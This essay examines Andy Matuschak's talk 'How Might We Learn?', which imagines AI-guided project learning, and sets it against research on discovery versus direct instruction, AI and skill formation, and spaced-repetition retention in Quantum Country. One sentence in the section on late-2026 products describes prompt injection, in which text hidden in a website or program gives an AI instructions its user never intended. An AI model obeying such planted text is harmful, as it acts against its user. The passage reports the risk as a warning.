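# Andy Matuschak's talk "How Might We Learn?" and its vision of learning with AI

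## The problem the talk sets out to solve

*How Might We Learn?* is a talk by Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software for reading, memory and study. He gave it at the University of California San Diego on 8 May 2024 and also published it as an essay. The talk is about adults who want to take up something difficult, such as a new scientific field, and how an AI system could help them learn what they need while they work on a project of their own. The background to the proposal is an old dispute in educational psychology over whether people learn best by taking part in real activities or need explanation and planned practice. Matuschak thinks each side is right about something the other denies.

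Matuschak gave the talk at Design@Large, a lecture series at the university's Design Lab. In its announcement, *AI and the New Information Age* (2024), titled after that spring's theme, the lab introduced him as someone who had helped build iOS, the iPhone's operating system, at Apple and had led research and development at Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons online. Since 2019, supporters on the membership site Patreon have paid for his research. His current work is less certain. In a copy of his home page that circulated as *Tools for thought*, he reports that he has been on "para-academic leave" since late 2025, helping to make Pico, "a conservatory for human attention". In another version, he describes himself as an independent researcher with a crowdfunded grant and doesn't mention the leave. That version is undated, so it may come from before or after the leave.

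### Growth without studying

Matuschak opens the talk by asking the audience about the most rewarding periods of growth in their lives. He has noticed two patterns in people's answers. First, they learned a great deal when learning wasn't their goal, while starting a company, doing research, making art or following a curiosity. Second, the learning worked, in that years later they still had the understanding and felt changed by it. Immersion here means learning by taking part in a real activity. Matuschak calls it implicit learning, and others call it discovery learning or situated learning.

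This is rare because people who dive into an unfamiliar subject often get stuck, or copy what others do without knowing why it works. They usually put the project aside and take a course or read a book. Matuschak says this disappoints too, because the knowledge proves fragile when they try to use it, and they have forgotten about half of it by then. His complaint is partly about transfer, which means using what you learned in one setting in a different one.

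The stories of growth are weak evidence for how often immersion works. People asked about the most rewarding times of their lives recall the occasions when immersion succeeded, not the start-up where they floundered and learned little. Matuschak warns of a similar error in *Exorcising us of the Primer* (2024), an essay about the fictional teaching book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. He cautions technologists who admire the few games that teach well that they are looking at survivors. His own experience suggests that immersion can work, but not very often. In the same essay, he recalls that "just diving in" has frequently left him stuck or occupied with trivialities, and that his best periods came when he happened on a route with enough support to keep him moving but not so much that the work felt fake.

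### The case for each school

The case for immersion begins with motivation. In a 2007 reply to critics of inquiry teaching, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn argued that students' performance depends on what they think the material means, how they relate it to themselves and whether they see it as worth learning. Kuhn added that students can find out why scientists do what they do only by doing some science. In *Kirschner et al.*, his reading notes on the exchange, Matuschak calls the emphasis on motivation the most compelling part of Kuhn's reply.

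The school also argues that what people can later recall depends on the circumstances in which they learned it. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, infer that people who will have to use science on ill-defined problems should learn it on such problems. Another argument concerns the community of practice, the people who do a kind of work together and from whom newcomers learn it. Matuschak describes learning a subject as partly becoming someone who practises it, with some of its values and its way of seeing the world. Those are hard to acquire by reading on one's own.

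Guided learning means learning through explanation, worked examples and planned practice. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006), which started the modern round of the dispute, argues that learners need this guidance because of how memory is structured. Working memory, where conscious thought takes place, holds about seven new items by a classic estimate and perhaps four by a later one. The number may fall to two or three when the person has to do something with the items. These limits apply only to new material. Long-term memory can supply familiar material in any quantity, which is why chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look but do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed randomly.

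A beginner with a real problem has no such store to draw on and must search for a solution. The search occupies working memory and leaves little capacity for storing anything, so a person can work at a problem for a long time, or even solve it, and learn almost nothing. On this view, practising a discipline is a different activity from learning it, and it is a mistake to teach students by having them imitate researchers.

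Kirschner and colleagues back the argument with controlled experiments. Algebra students who studied worked examples learned more than students who solved the equivalent problems. In a 2004 study by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, far more science pupils learned from direct instruction with examples than from discovery, and the few who succeeded by discovery were no better at applying what they had learned to new situations. Richard Clark, one of the three authors, had earlier found that weaker students who chose the less guided version of a course tended to like it although they learned less from it. That is a problem for any argument based on people's happiest memories of learning, since they may have enjoyed methods that taught them less.

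Their paper also explains that worked examples help less as learners gain expertise and eventually hinder them, because reading a solution they could have produced themselves only adds to their cognitive load. Good support therefore has to be scaffolding, which is help that lets learners do what they can't yet do alone and that fades as their skill grows.

In his notes, Matuschak thinks Kirschner and colleagues are right in their central criticism, that advocates of immersion underrate memory and the mechanisms of cognition. But he also accuses Kirschner and colleagues of having no interest in motivation, feeling or meaning.

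### What happens when teachers combine them

Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied that the 2006 paper had grouped quite different methods together. They agreed that unguided discovery does not work, but pointed out that teachers and software give a great deal of help in problem-based learning, where students work through a realistic case in groups, and in inquiry learning, where they investigate a question with data. One modelling program, for example, does not let pupils test a model until they have planned it. Teachers also lecture, usually briefly and once the problem has made students want the information. Schmidt, Loyens and colleagues (2007), in *Problem-based learning is compatible with human cognitive architecture*, likewise accepted that beginners need guidance and denied that problem-based learning withholds it. By this point nobody in the exchange was defending pure immersion for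 beginners, and the remaining disagreement was about how much guidance to give, and when.

Some of the studies that Hmelo-Silver and colleagues cite concern when to give an explanation. Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford had students try to explain data from real memory experiments before hearing a lecture on memory. Those students learned much more from the lecture than students who heard it without that preparation. In a later study, ninth graders who began by exploring statistical problems learned more from a subsequent lecture than classmates who began with a worked example that the instructor explained. These results are good evidence that an explanation helps people more when they already have a use for it.

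Other studies compare whole programmes:

| Learners | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,803 middle-school pupils in a large Midwestern US district | Up to three project-based science units, against 17,562 pupils in comparison schools | Higher pass rates on the state exam; total scores 14% and 13% better in the two cohorts |
| MBA students | Problem-based teaching and lectures, in random order, for two concepts | No difference in factual knowledge; better integrated essays after problem-based teaching |
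| Elementary-school readers | Strategy lessons with choice, hands-on work and collaboration, against strategy lessons alone and ordinary teaching | The combined programme did best |

The reading study comes closest to isolating Matuschak's point, because one comparison group received the guidance without the choice or the hands-on work. But the programme still added several things at once. The MBA students are closest to his audience of adults, and they improved in how well they connected ideas rather than in how much they knew.

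Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) replied that their critics' attempts to reconcile such methods with research on cognition ended in contradictions. According to Matuschak's notes, they added that many of the favourable studies compared entirely different curricula, with different students in different places, and so could not show which ingredient had helped. They also asked, he reports, why teachers should give only some guidance if guidance is good. Matuschak thinks this question is fair. He suspects that the reluctance to guide fully is either ideological or reflects a trade-off that its defenders never spell out, giving up some clarity to keep the work authentic and motivating.

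The argument resumed in the 2020s along similar lines. In 2022, Zhang, Kirschner, Cobern and Sweller asserted that direct instruction is superior overall. In *Let's talk evidence* (2023), de Jong, Lazonder and eleven colleagues, including Hmelo-Silver and Chinn, argued for combining it with inquiry. According to The Hechinger Report's *Two groups of scholars revive the debate over inquiry vs direct instruction*, critics of inquiry mainly object that much of the evidence for it comes from classrooms with no comparison group, and from programmes that changed other things at the same time. De Jong's group granted that the research does not show inquiry to be unequivocally superior. Sweller, Zhang and colleagues responded in December 2023.

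The evidence suggests that beginners do badly when left alone, and that well-guided projects can match or beat ordinary teaching, most clearly on tasks that ask students to apply what they know. It is much harder to say whether such projects would beat equally careful direct teaching, and Hmelo-Silver and colleagues themselves wrote in 2007 that the right balance was still unclear. Nearly all the learners in these studies were students working towards goals that someone else had set.

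### The graphics course

Matuschak regards project-based courses as the obvious compromise, but thinks they often deliver the worst of both approaches. The instructor arranges projects in order of difficulty, hoping to keep the motivation of real work while controlling what students meet and when. At university, Matuschak wanted to program 3D games and took such a course in computer graphics. A few weeks in, he was writing a ray-marching shader, a small program that steps along lines of sight to work out what each one hits, to make bump mapping, a way of giving flat surfaces the look of texture, more efficient. He describes this as "a project I didn't care about, implementing math I didn't understand". Because the course took projects seriously, it had no long readings or problem sets, so he was translating formulas into code without following them.

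Two separate things had gone wrong: someone else had chosen the project, and the course had removed the explanations. Choosing his own project would have restored his interest but left the mathematics as obscure as before, while a good textbook would have explained the mathematics without restoring his interest. Teachers of programming are familiar with the second problem. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, learning to program by programming seems obviously right, but research gives strong evidence that computing teachers are going about it wrongly.

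Matuschak's example is a single course, so it cannot show that project courses usually fail. He describes a bad way of running them, perhaps a common one. The Midwestern pupils were also following units that other people had designed, and their exam results improved.

### When immersion needs help

According to Matuschak, immersion works unaided when two conditions hold. The material must be simple enough, relative to what the person already knows, to make sense of on the fly. Ordinary participation must also keep bringing back everything important, so that the person becomes fluent. He believes that one or the other condition fails most of the time.

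The condition about complexity turns the argument of Kirschner and colleagues into a test that a learner could apply. In one experiment they cite, exploration overloaded beginners, who learned less from it than from worked examples, while more knowledgeable learners did equally well with either. The same project can therefore be a good introduction for one person and far too complex for another. Learners also need repetition to remember what they have understood. A programmer who joins a new team will soon know the commands that everyone types daily, but will gradually forget an idea that the work calls for twice a year, however well they understood it the first time. To provide this repetition, Matuschak looks to memory systems, programs that schedule recall at growing intervals.

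He offers no figures for how often the conditions fail. For the people he has in mind, adults entering a technical field from outside, the complexity condition will fail almost by definition. The two conditions also seem incomplete, since unaided immersion presumably also requires that the work, or someone nearby, exposes errors. Kirschner and colleagues report that students who learn science by pure discovery, with minimal feedback, often form misconceptions. Repetition makes mistaken ideas fluent as readily as correct ones.

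Matuschak's synthesis follows from the two conditions. The project remains the main activity, and the learner gets guidance wherever they cannot manage alone. If a topic needs separate study, that study should serve the project. He says he had worked on this idea for years and was mostly stuck until AI helped him make some progress.

As a theory of teaching, this is close to the one Hmelo-Silver and colleagues were already defending, in which learners start with a real problem and get explanations when the problem requires them. But in an inquiry classroom, curriculum designers choose the problem, so they can work out in advance where pupils are likely to get stuck and prepare help for those points. Matuschak wants learners to set their own agenda, so they will pick projects that nobody has prepared for. No teacher could write help for every such learner, and he expects AI to produce it as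 they work. The classroom studies therefore lend some support to his view of when help should come, but they cannot show that help improvised by AI would be good enough.

Tying explanations to one project also carries a risk that Matuschak does not discuss in the talk. Kirschner and colleagues cite research by Vimla Patel and others on medical students who learned basic science through clinical cases. The students had trouble separating the science from the particular cases, and their explanations were more elaborate but less coherent and contained more errors. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues object that the study compared students from very different universities on a single task, and that later research has not consistently found the loss of accuracy. But if the effect is even partly real, explanations that always refer to one project could motivate a learner like Sam, the software engineer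 Matuschak invents to illustrate his proposal, while reducing the transfer of knowledge to other situations, which Matuschak complains ordinary courses fail to provide.

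## How the imagined learner works with the AI

In a story of six scenes, Matuschak imagines how an AI could help a learner named Sam. Sam studied computer science at university and writes software for a large technology company, but the job has become rather dull. Sam is far more excited by new results in brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain so that a person can control a device. Looking for a way to contribute, Sam opens the research papers but gets stuck because too many topics are unfamiliar at once. The AI system in the story doesn't exist, so the story describes what Matuschak wants and offers no evidence that it would work.

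### Starting the project

Sam asks the AI for a useful way to take part. To learn what Sam can already do and is interested in, the AI gets Sam's permission to look through old documents on the hard drive to find university coursework, work projects to see current skills, and browsing history to see interests. Reproducing the data analysis in one paper looks like a good fit. Sam then notices that the researchers wrote their own Python package for it and never published it. Sam has built open-source tools before and decides to write a public version of the package's pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw brain signals into usable data.

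Sam starts coding with an open dataset. Matuschak's AI works from Sam's aim, the code and the paper that Sam is trying to follow. It proposes an implementation as a set of changes, which Sam can look through in the editor. An assistant like GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor, can give Sam only limited help because it doesn't have the paper.

Sam asks what the setting `axis=1` means in one line of the code. It sets the direction in which Python processes a table of numbers. If each row holds the signal from one electrode and each column one moment in time, `axis=1` runs the operation along each electrode's signal. If the rows and columns were swapped, the same code would still run but would blend different electrodes together. A correct explanation therefore depends on the dataset's notes as well as on the code and the paper. The AI underlines the assumptions it has taken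 from these sources. Clicking one opens the dataset's notes at the relevant line, so Sam can check the explanation without already knowing the answer.

### The live figure

The pipeline also needs a downsampling step, which reduces the number of measurements per second. For this step, the AI builds a piece of dynamic media, an interactive figure. Sam tries different sampling rates and sees some of the signal's peaks vanish. The figure uses the same data and code libraries as Sam's notebook, a document that combines code with its results. Sam can also edit the figure's source code or reuse parts of it.

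Suppose, for example, that the electrodes take 1,000 measurements a second and the code keeps every tenth one. The remaining measurements are 10 milliseconds apart, so a peak that lasts 2 milliseconds will usually fall between them and disappear from the data.

Fast oscillations cause a less obvious problem. Capturing a wave requires more than two measurements per cycle, so the sampling rate must exceed twice the highest frequency in the signal, which is called the Nyquist rate. For a wave of 80 cycles a second, the Nyquist rate is 160 measurements a second, but Sam has kept only 100. The wave completes eight-tenths of a cycle between measurements, which looks the same as moving back two-tenths, just as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly backwards. The reduced data will therefore contain a wave of 20 cycles a second that was never in the brain. To prevent this, Sam has to filter out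 frequencies of 50 cycles a second and above before discarding any measurements. Code that keeps every tenth value without filtering still runs without an error and draws a plausible graph, so someone who had copied it might report the slow rhythm as a finding.

### The textbook and the meetup

Sam gets stuck again on band-pass filters, which keep only the frequencies within a chosen range. Short chat answers no longer help much because Sam lacks the underlying concepts, such as the frequency domain, which describes a signal by how much of each frequency it contains. The AI recommends a thousand-page undergraduate textbook and marks three routes through it in the table of contents. A 25-page route explains what the filters do and why, a longer one adds the mathematics, and the longest prepares Sam to implement filters. The AI also adds notes throughout the book that connect the material to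 Sam's project, picks out useful exercises, and inserts questions for Sam.

Choosing the pages is hard because old coursework shows what Sam once studied but not how much of it Sam still remembers. If Sam has forgotten the trigonometry needed to follow the 25 pages, reading only those pages won't be enough, and the AI would have to discover this from Sam's questions and mistakes.

Matuschak prefers laying personal notes over a shared text to having an AI write a new book for each reader, as some technologists would. His reason is that every field has key works that its members can all refer to, and these give its culture common ground. This matters for Sam, who wants to talk to people who know the standard books. Many readers have also had the chance to catch errors in a published textbook, whereas the only reader of a generated one would be a beginner. Still, two people who follow different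 short routes through a book have less in common than two who read all of it. Matuschak would ideally like the shared works to be dynamic media, and until authors rewrite them, he imagines the AI making live versions of their printed figures.

Sam needs more than reading to become part of the field, so the AI suggests a local neurotechnology meetup. Sam gets to know a scientist there, and they arrange to have coffee. Sam records the conversation with permission, and the AI turns a moment that surprised Sam into a question for later reflection. That question goes in with the AI-written practice questions Sam answers while waiting for the bus.

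Matuschak identifies four design principles in the story. Learners should get guidance while they do real work, as when the AI explains a line of code in the editor or builds a figure from Sam's data. Study should stay connected to the learner's real purpose, so the AI marks routes through the textbook and annotates them for the project. It should be easier to enter a field and meet the people in it, and both the choice of project and the meetup help with this. Finally, learning should last and deepen over time, which is the purpose of the practice questions.

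### What products can do in late 2026

In 2024 Matuschak had to imagine software that could read and act across all of Sam's programs. Companies now sell software that does much of this. AiSeek's *Gemini gains Mac computer control across apps, files and the web* (2026) describes a November release that lets Google's Gemini carry out tasks across a Mac's programs, files and websites while the user watches, approves actions and chooses which programs it may enter. So far it is available only to English-speaking subscribers in the United States. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a Mac feature named Computer History. IT Brief New Zealand explains that it logs clicks, typing and switches between programs, and turns the log into written summaries that ChatGPT can consult. According to OpenAI's help page *using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can draw only on activity the feature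 has captured, so the log would start without the years of background that Sam's AI has. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reports a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive that a ChatGPT which continuously monitors the screen, meetings and calls could arrive within six months.

Matuschak lets the AI read everything on Sam's screen only if Sam has agreed and the AI runs on Sam's own computer. Computer History requires consent, since it is off by default and users choose which programs and websites to include. But it doesn't run entirely on the Mac, because the app sends the temporary files recorded there to OpenAI to produce the summaries, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI says it doesn't keep these files or train on them. The summaries are stored on the Mac, but MacStories points out that when a question draws on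 them, they are sent to OpenAI with the request. OpenAI's Dots, agents that search for flats or plan appointments in the background, run on virtual computers in the cloud, as WinFuture's *ChatGPT Dots* (2026) reports. Windows 11's Recall comes closer to Matuschak's condition, since Microsoft promises to keep its snapshots of the user's activity on the machine. In Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*, the reporter still avoids it.

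Sam's permission is also not enough when other people are involved. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI tells users to turn off Computer History while communicating with others unless those people have expressly agreed. OpenAI also warns that the feature increases the risk of prompt injection, in which text hidden in a website or program contains instructions for the AI that the user never intended.

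These products have a different purpose from Sam's AI. OpenAI promotes Computer History as a way to resume unfinished tasks and automate repeated ones. A learning assistant needs some record of what Sam understands, which a log of clicks does not provide. However, ChatGPT and Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, have learning modes that Anthropic says are designed to foster understanding.

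Annotating the textbook is also difficult because the AI has to change how somebody else's reading program works. In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT, Matuschak (2026) blames the economics of software. Development is expensive, so companies build one package for a large market, and users can combine it with other tools only where the developers planned for it. Plugins for programs such as Photoshop get their own panel and can't alter the main workspace. Researchers have built tools that colour a paper's key sentences, mark citations the user has already read or link passages to a recording of the author's talk. Each works only in its own reading program, so readers can't use them together.

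Matuschak demonstrates a way round this. The text editor in the writing app Obsidian consists largely of plugins. Each plugin declares the changes it should make, and the framework combines them. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, built two elaborate plugins for him, and he didn't supervise the code. One finds the passages he has quoted aloud while reading, and the other keeps a recording synchronised with its transcript. The two worked together although neither contained code for the other. He has also made a prototype reader in the same way, which shows coloured sentences and marked citations on one page. Sam's notes in the textbook would need a reader of this kind. The live figure seems easier to build, since a designer on Matuschak's team used agents to turn pencil sketches of a three-dimensional visualisation into a prototype running on real data.

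### Does help inside the work teach?

With this much support, Sam could finish the pipeline without learning any signal processing. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar worry in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant that could read their code and would write the full solution on request. Both groups could use web search and written instructions. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as possible, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

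The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. The median programmer without AI had run into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned the library by resolving those errors.

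From screen recordings, they also distinguished six ways of using the assistant:

| How the programmers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
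| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who used the assistant to understand the code averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. This approach seems to have protected their learning without adding to it. That is uncertain, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. A single request for an explanation evidently wasn't enough, since 21 of the 25 people in the AI group made one. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

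Sam's question about `axis=1` resembles the approaches associated with high scores. But Sam can also get a finished implementation with one click, and the story doesn't require Sam to understand the code before using it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, partly because people no longer have to work out what to ask. Some participants spent minutes composing a single question, and that effort may have helped them, but an AI that can already see Sam's screen would remove much of it.

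In other respects the trial was a harsh test of Matuschak's idea. The programmers earned a flat fee, had to hurry and had no project of their own that depended on Trio, whereas Sam chose the pipeline and has a reason to care whether it is right. The trial also lasted only about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence about learning over the months that Sam's project might take. Motivation may not be enough protection, though. In his MIT talk Matuschak admits that he and his collaborators have caught themselves going back and forth with agents to avoid thinking carefully about a problem, even though they were developing their own ideas.

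Longer-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. The study links a pattern in users' practice records to AI use. That pattern was associated with slower skill growth among users who had no connection to two elite contests, but not among those on the contests' rosters. The study interprets this to mean that the contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Because users were not assigned to the groups, other differences between the groups could explain the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats the effect of delegating work to AI as an open question and interprets existing trials as suggesting that the effect depends on whether the learner or the AI does the thinking.

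### What Sam still has reason to learn

A coding agent can now build Sam's whole pipeline from the paper and the dataset, which raises the question of why Sam should study filters at all. *What's worth learning if we have AGI?* (Matuschak, 2024), a public letter written two months before the talk, considers what people will need to know once AI is very powerful. It separates tasks that someone can specify completely from those in which people discover what they want as they work. When GPT-4 translated an algorithm from JavaScript to Python for Matuschak, it made serious mistakes because the two languages handle numbers differently, and he had to fix them himself. He expected that people would eventually not need that knowledge, since the model already had all the information required for a correct answer. A composer can't hand over a cello concerto in the same way, because composers discover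 what a piece should be by trying out themes.

By this test, much of Sam's project is translation, because Sam has to reproduce an analysis the paper already describes. The project is probably also less useful now as a way into the field, since the researchers could ask an agent for the same package.

Sam's stronger reasons to learn concern the work that comes after the pipeline. People who steer an AI through open-ended work need what Matuschak calls taste, which is a repertoire of ideas and techniques, a sense of how each would affect the work, and the ability to judge the result. They develop taste by applying basic techniques themselves, and he asks how anyone will develop it if an AI solves every problem from start to finish. Technical knowledge also helps people form goals. Somebody had to understand what was wrong with earlier digital currencies to conceive of Bitcoin, and Sam will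 need to know what a filter removes before asking a sensible new question about brain signals. This argument favours the 25-page route over the one that teaches Sam to implement filters, because a filter's inputs and outputs are easy to specify. But Matuschak worries about giving up routine work altogether, since people sometimes notice something important while doing it.

Matuschak is much less certain about the natural sciences, where answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. A cell biologist must know enough to ask meaningful questions, and he doesn't know whether that requires most of a normal syllabus. Sam's field includes both factual questions, such as what a brain signal encodes, and questions that depend partly on the user, such as what a device should do.

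The letter also gives reasons that would hold even if Sam's knowledge added nothing to the research. When only a few people understand the tools that everyone depends on, the rest lose some control over their own lives. In his working notes, *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, Matuschak doubts that a small reserve of general learning, such as the Great Books, could preserve that control without technical knowledge. People will also still want to play the cello when an AI can perform perfectly, because they enjoy making the sound. Sam took up brain-computer interfaces out of curiosity about how they work, and a finished package from an agent would leave most of that curiosity unsatisfied.

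## Can AI-written practice make knowledge last?

By the end of the first day, Sam has made progress on the pipeline and understands several new topics. Matuschak warns that Sam will probably forget much of this, because the project may not use some of these ideas again for weeks. In the story, the AI writes questions for Sam to practice with in the meantime. This part of the proposal is supported by more data than the rest, but most of the data come from questions that people wrote. Matuschak and a collaborator have since tested whether AI models can also write such questions.

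### Recall at growing intervals

Retrieval practice strengthens a memory by making a person recall something instead of rereading it. After each successful recall, the person forgets more slowly, so the next attempt can wait longer. Someone who waits too long has to look up the answer, which strengthens the memory much less, and may well have to look it up again next time. The timing sometimes works out by accident in everyday life, for instance when a topic someone has read about comes up in conversation that evening and they need it for a project two days later. Memory systems schedule recall this way on purpose, a method called spaced repetition.

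Language learners and medical students mostly use these systems for vocabulary and basic facts. Matuschak uses one for scientific papers, lectures and even memorable meals, and says ten minutes a day is enough to maintain thousands of questions and add up to forty new ones. He and the physicist Michael Nielsen built Quantum Country, a free online book, to see whether the method would work for a difficult conceptual subject. According to its *A free introduction to quantum computing and quantum mechanics*, readers need some linear algebra and complex numbers but no knowledge of the subject.

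The first chapter contains 112 questions, in small sets that interrupt the text every few minutes. Readers think of an answer, reveal the correct one and mark themselves right or wrong. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) describe the book's schedule at the time. A question answered correctly in the text came back after five days, then two weeks, then a month. After five successful reviews, the gap had grown to four months. A wrong answer moved the question back one step.

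### What Quantum Country's readers remembered

Most readers take about four hours to read the first chapter. In the talk, Matuschak reports that after about an hour and a half of practice in total, the median reader could go more than two months without practicing and still answer at least 90% of the questions correctly.

His graph of this result rises exponentially, which suggests that each round of practice makes readers remember for much longer than the one before. In *Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential benefit of practice*, Matuschak concedes that the graph is misleading. It counts only the gaps between reviews that the software scheduled, so a reader who could have remembered an answer for two months from the start would still show a gap of a few days at first. In a later trial with longer gaps, readers could leave the easiest questions for two months before the first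 review and lose only a few percentage points.

Either some of the practice was unnecessary or the questions gave away their answers. One question asks what you get when you multiply the X matrix by itself. The answer is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and a reader who remembers anything about X can probably guess it, since few other answers would be worth asking about. In *Quantum Country's high recall accuracy rates may mask forgetting because of cuing*, Matuschak judged 48 of the 112 questions to be free of such hints. Readers answered 81% of those correctly when the first review came after a week and 76% when it came after two months. For the other questions, the figures were 89% and 86%. Hints therefore raise the scores, but they don't explain why the scores fall so slowly.

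To test what readers would remember without practice, Matuschak and Nielsen removed nine questions from the chapter for some readers and added them to a review session a month later. In the talk, Matuschak compares these readers with two groups who had practised the nine questions. He also gives results for the quarter of readers who had missed the most questions during their first reading.

| Practice on the nine questions | All readers, a month later | Weakest quarter, a month later |
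|---|---|---|
| None | Most missed the three hardest; about 30% missed the middle three and 15% the easiest three | Most had forgotten two-thirds |
| While reading, with a repeat the next day for any they missed | Noticeably better, but many still missed some | About half had forgotten about half |
| The same, plus one more round after a week | At least 90% of readers got each question right | Did quite well |

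The extra round took less than a minute, since readers spend about six seconds on a question. Its large benefit to the weakest quarter is encouraging, because a method that worked only for people with good memories wouldn't be much use to someone like Sam.

The experiment is weaker evidence about forgetting than it appears from the table. In a 2020 version, some readers first saw the nine questions five days after reading and others a month after. The median reader got five right in the first group and six in the second. In *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal*, Matuschak concludes that the experiment seems not to have measured any forgetting. Readers may have lost the details within five days, or never learned them. They were also still practising the chapter's other questions, some of which draw on the same ideas, so they were getting some indirect practice.

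The comparison also favours the readers who practised, because they had already seen the test questions word for word and the others had not. Under the plan in Matuschak's *2020-01 Quantum Country efficacy experiment*, the analysis would also drop readers in the normal practice group who had repeated the questions fewer than twice before the test, leaving the more diligent ones. The experiment does support the claim that a little well-timed practice makes people much more likely to answer the same questions correctly a month later.

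Readers also graded themselves, and a generous reader could count a half-remembered answer as correct. They chose to read a technical book and to keep answering its emails, so they aren't typical learners. Some of the early retention figures cover only people who had answered at least 80% of the questions before their first review session. In *Quantum Country readers reliably develop detailed retention for embedded questions*, Matuschak asks whether such readers already knew the material or would have remembered it anyway. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, he rates the evidence as strong that people who complete the reviews remember what they read, moderate that this takes little time, and only "emerging" that they would remember much less otherwise. As of 2023, he had no evidence that the effect extends to other subjects.

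None of these figures measures what readers can do with what they remember. One reader told Matuschak and Nielsen that he had expected to be lost ten minutes into a visitor's technical seminar but had followed it for 40 or 45. But in *Retrieval practice and transfer learning*, a note from the month before the talk, Matuschak says his general impression is that knowledge practised in this way is brittle and transfers poorly. The book's readers can't settle whether it transfers, because most of them are reading out of curiosity and have no work that requires quantum computing. Sam does have work that uses what is being practised, and would notice if an answer that came easily on the bus didn't come to mind while working on the code.

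### Practice that changes

After years of using memory systems, Matuschak has four complaints about them. First, after a few repetitions he recognises a question's wording and answers without really thinking, and he suspects that he then remembers the answer only in response to that wording. Second, the questions are necessarily somewhat abstract, so he may not see which piece of knowledge applies to a real problem. Third, the questions stay the same for years, so they preserve his understanding without deepening it. Fourth, they tend to read like textbook questions, with little connection to the project that made him study the subject.

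Sam's practice addresses each complaint. It appears in a widget on the home screen, and the AI varies a question each time it returns so that Sam can't rely on recognising the words. The questions ask Sam to apply an idea in some small way rather than define it, and they get harder as Sam becomes more confident. The AI bases them on Sam's highlights and earlier questions, and sets them in the context of the brain-signal project. When Sam has more time, the AI offers a larger task inside the notebook that holds the pipeline. Some questions are open-ended, and the AI replies with a further detail to consider. Sam can also tell the AI what is wrong with a question, and this feedback affects the questions it writes later.

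Changing the questions makes scheduling harder, a problem the talk doesn't discuss. When Sam misses a question they have answered before, the system can reasonably shorten the interval before the next review. If Sam misses a new question, they may have forgotten the idea, or the question may have been harder or badly worded.

In *A primitive for enabling environments*, Matuschak (2024) proposes building such a system from "situated ideas" instead of flashcards, which existing programs store with no record of the idea behind each card. A situated idea consists of a link to the full source, the passage the reader marked, and an optional comment on why it mattered. The software would use these to write new tasks over the years and to connect the idea with others the reader has saved. If Sam marked the textbook's passage on the Nyquist rate and added "is this why my peaks vanish?", Sam's first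 task might be to state the rate, and a later one might be to find the mistake in a colleague's code.

Matuschak wants software to write the tasks for two reasons. He thinks transfer requires surprise, and people can't surprise themselves with questions they wrote. He also learned from Quantum Country that motivated adults rarely want to study whatever an author has chosen for them. For example, one reader wants to know the theorems, while another wants to prove them. Highlighting lets readers choose what to study, and students already like it, but it is among the least effective ways to study. He wants a highlighter that helps people learn as well as they imagine highlighting does.

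When Matuschak wrote the essay in November 2024, AI models couldn't write good practice questions for anything beyond simple facts. He and Ozzie Kirkby were six weeks into a project to improve them. They assumed that a model that rarely wrote good questions would still be useful if a second program could discard the bad ones, so they began by training a classifier to score questions. They had more than two thousand scored examples, some written by hand and others by models. The classifier did well on new questions about texts it had already seen but much worse on questions about unfamiliar texts.

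### Can models write questions that last?

Software that works from highlights must decide what to ask about and then write a question that will still make sense much later. The choice is hard because one passage can support several questions. Matuschak observes in *In prompt generation, choosing reinforcement targets and writing prompts for those targets* that models often need a hint about which angle to take, which suggests that the optional comment in a situated idea is often needed.

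In 2026, Kirkby and Matuschak published a study at Memory Machines of how well AI models write and judge questions based on readers' highlights. They sorted the questions into four tiers. Questions in the lowest tier miss what the reader cared about. Those in the next tier are about the right thing but won't reliably bring back the same memory after a long gap. Questions in the top two tiers are usable.

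A faulty question can look fine on the day someone writes it. Suppose Sam highlights a sentence explaining that sampling too slowly turns a fast wave into a false slow one, and the AI asks, "What can go wrong when you downsample a signal?" With the page fresh in mind, Sam gives the intended answer. Six months later, Sam might answer that short peaks disappear, and would then have to either mark a correct answer wrong or accept it and stop practicing the original idea. A better question would have only one answer and make sense without the page, such as "Why can an 80-cycle-per-second wave appear as a 20-cycle-per-second wave when you keep only 100 measurements a second?"

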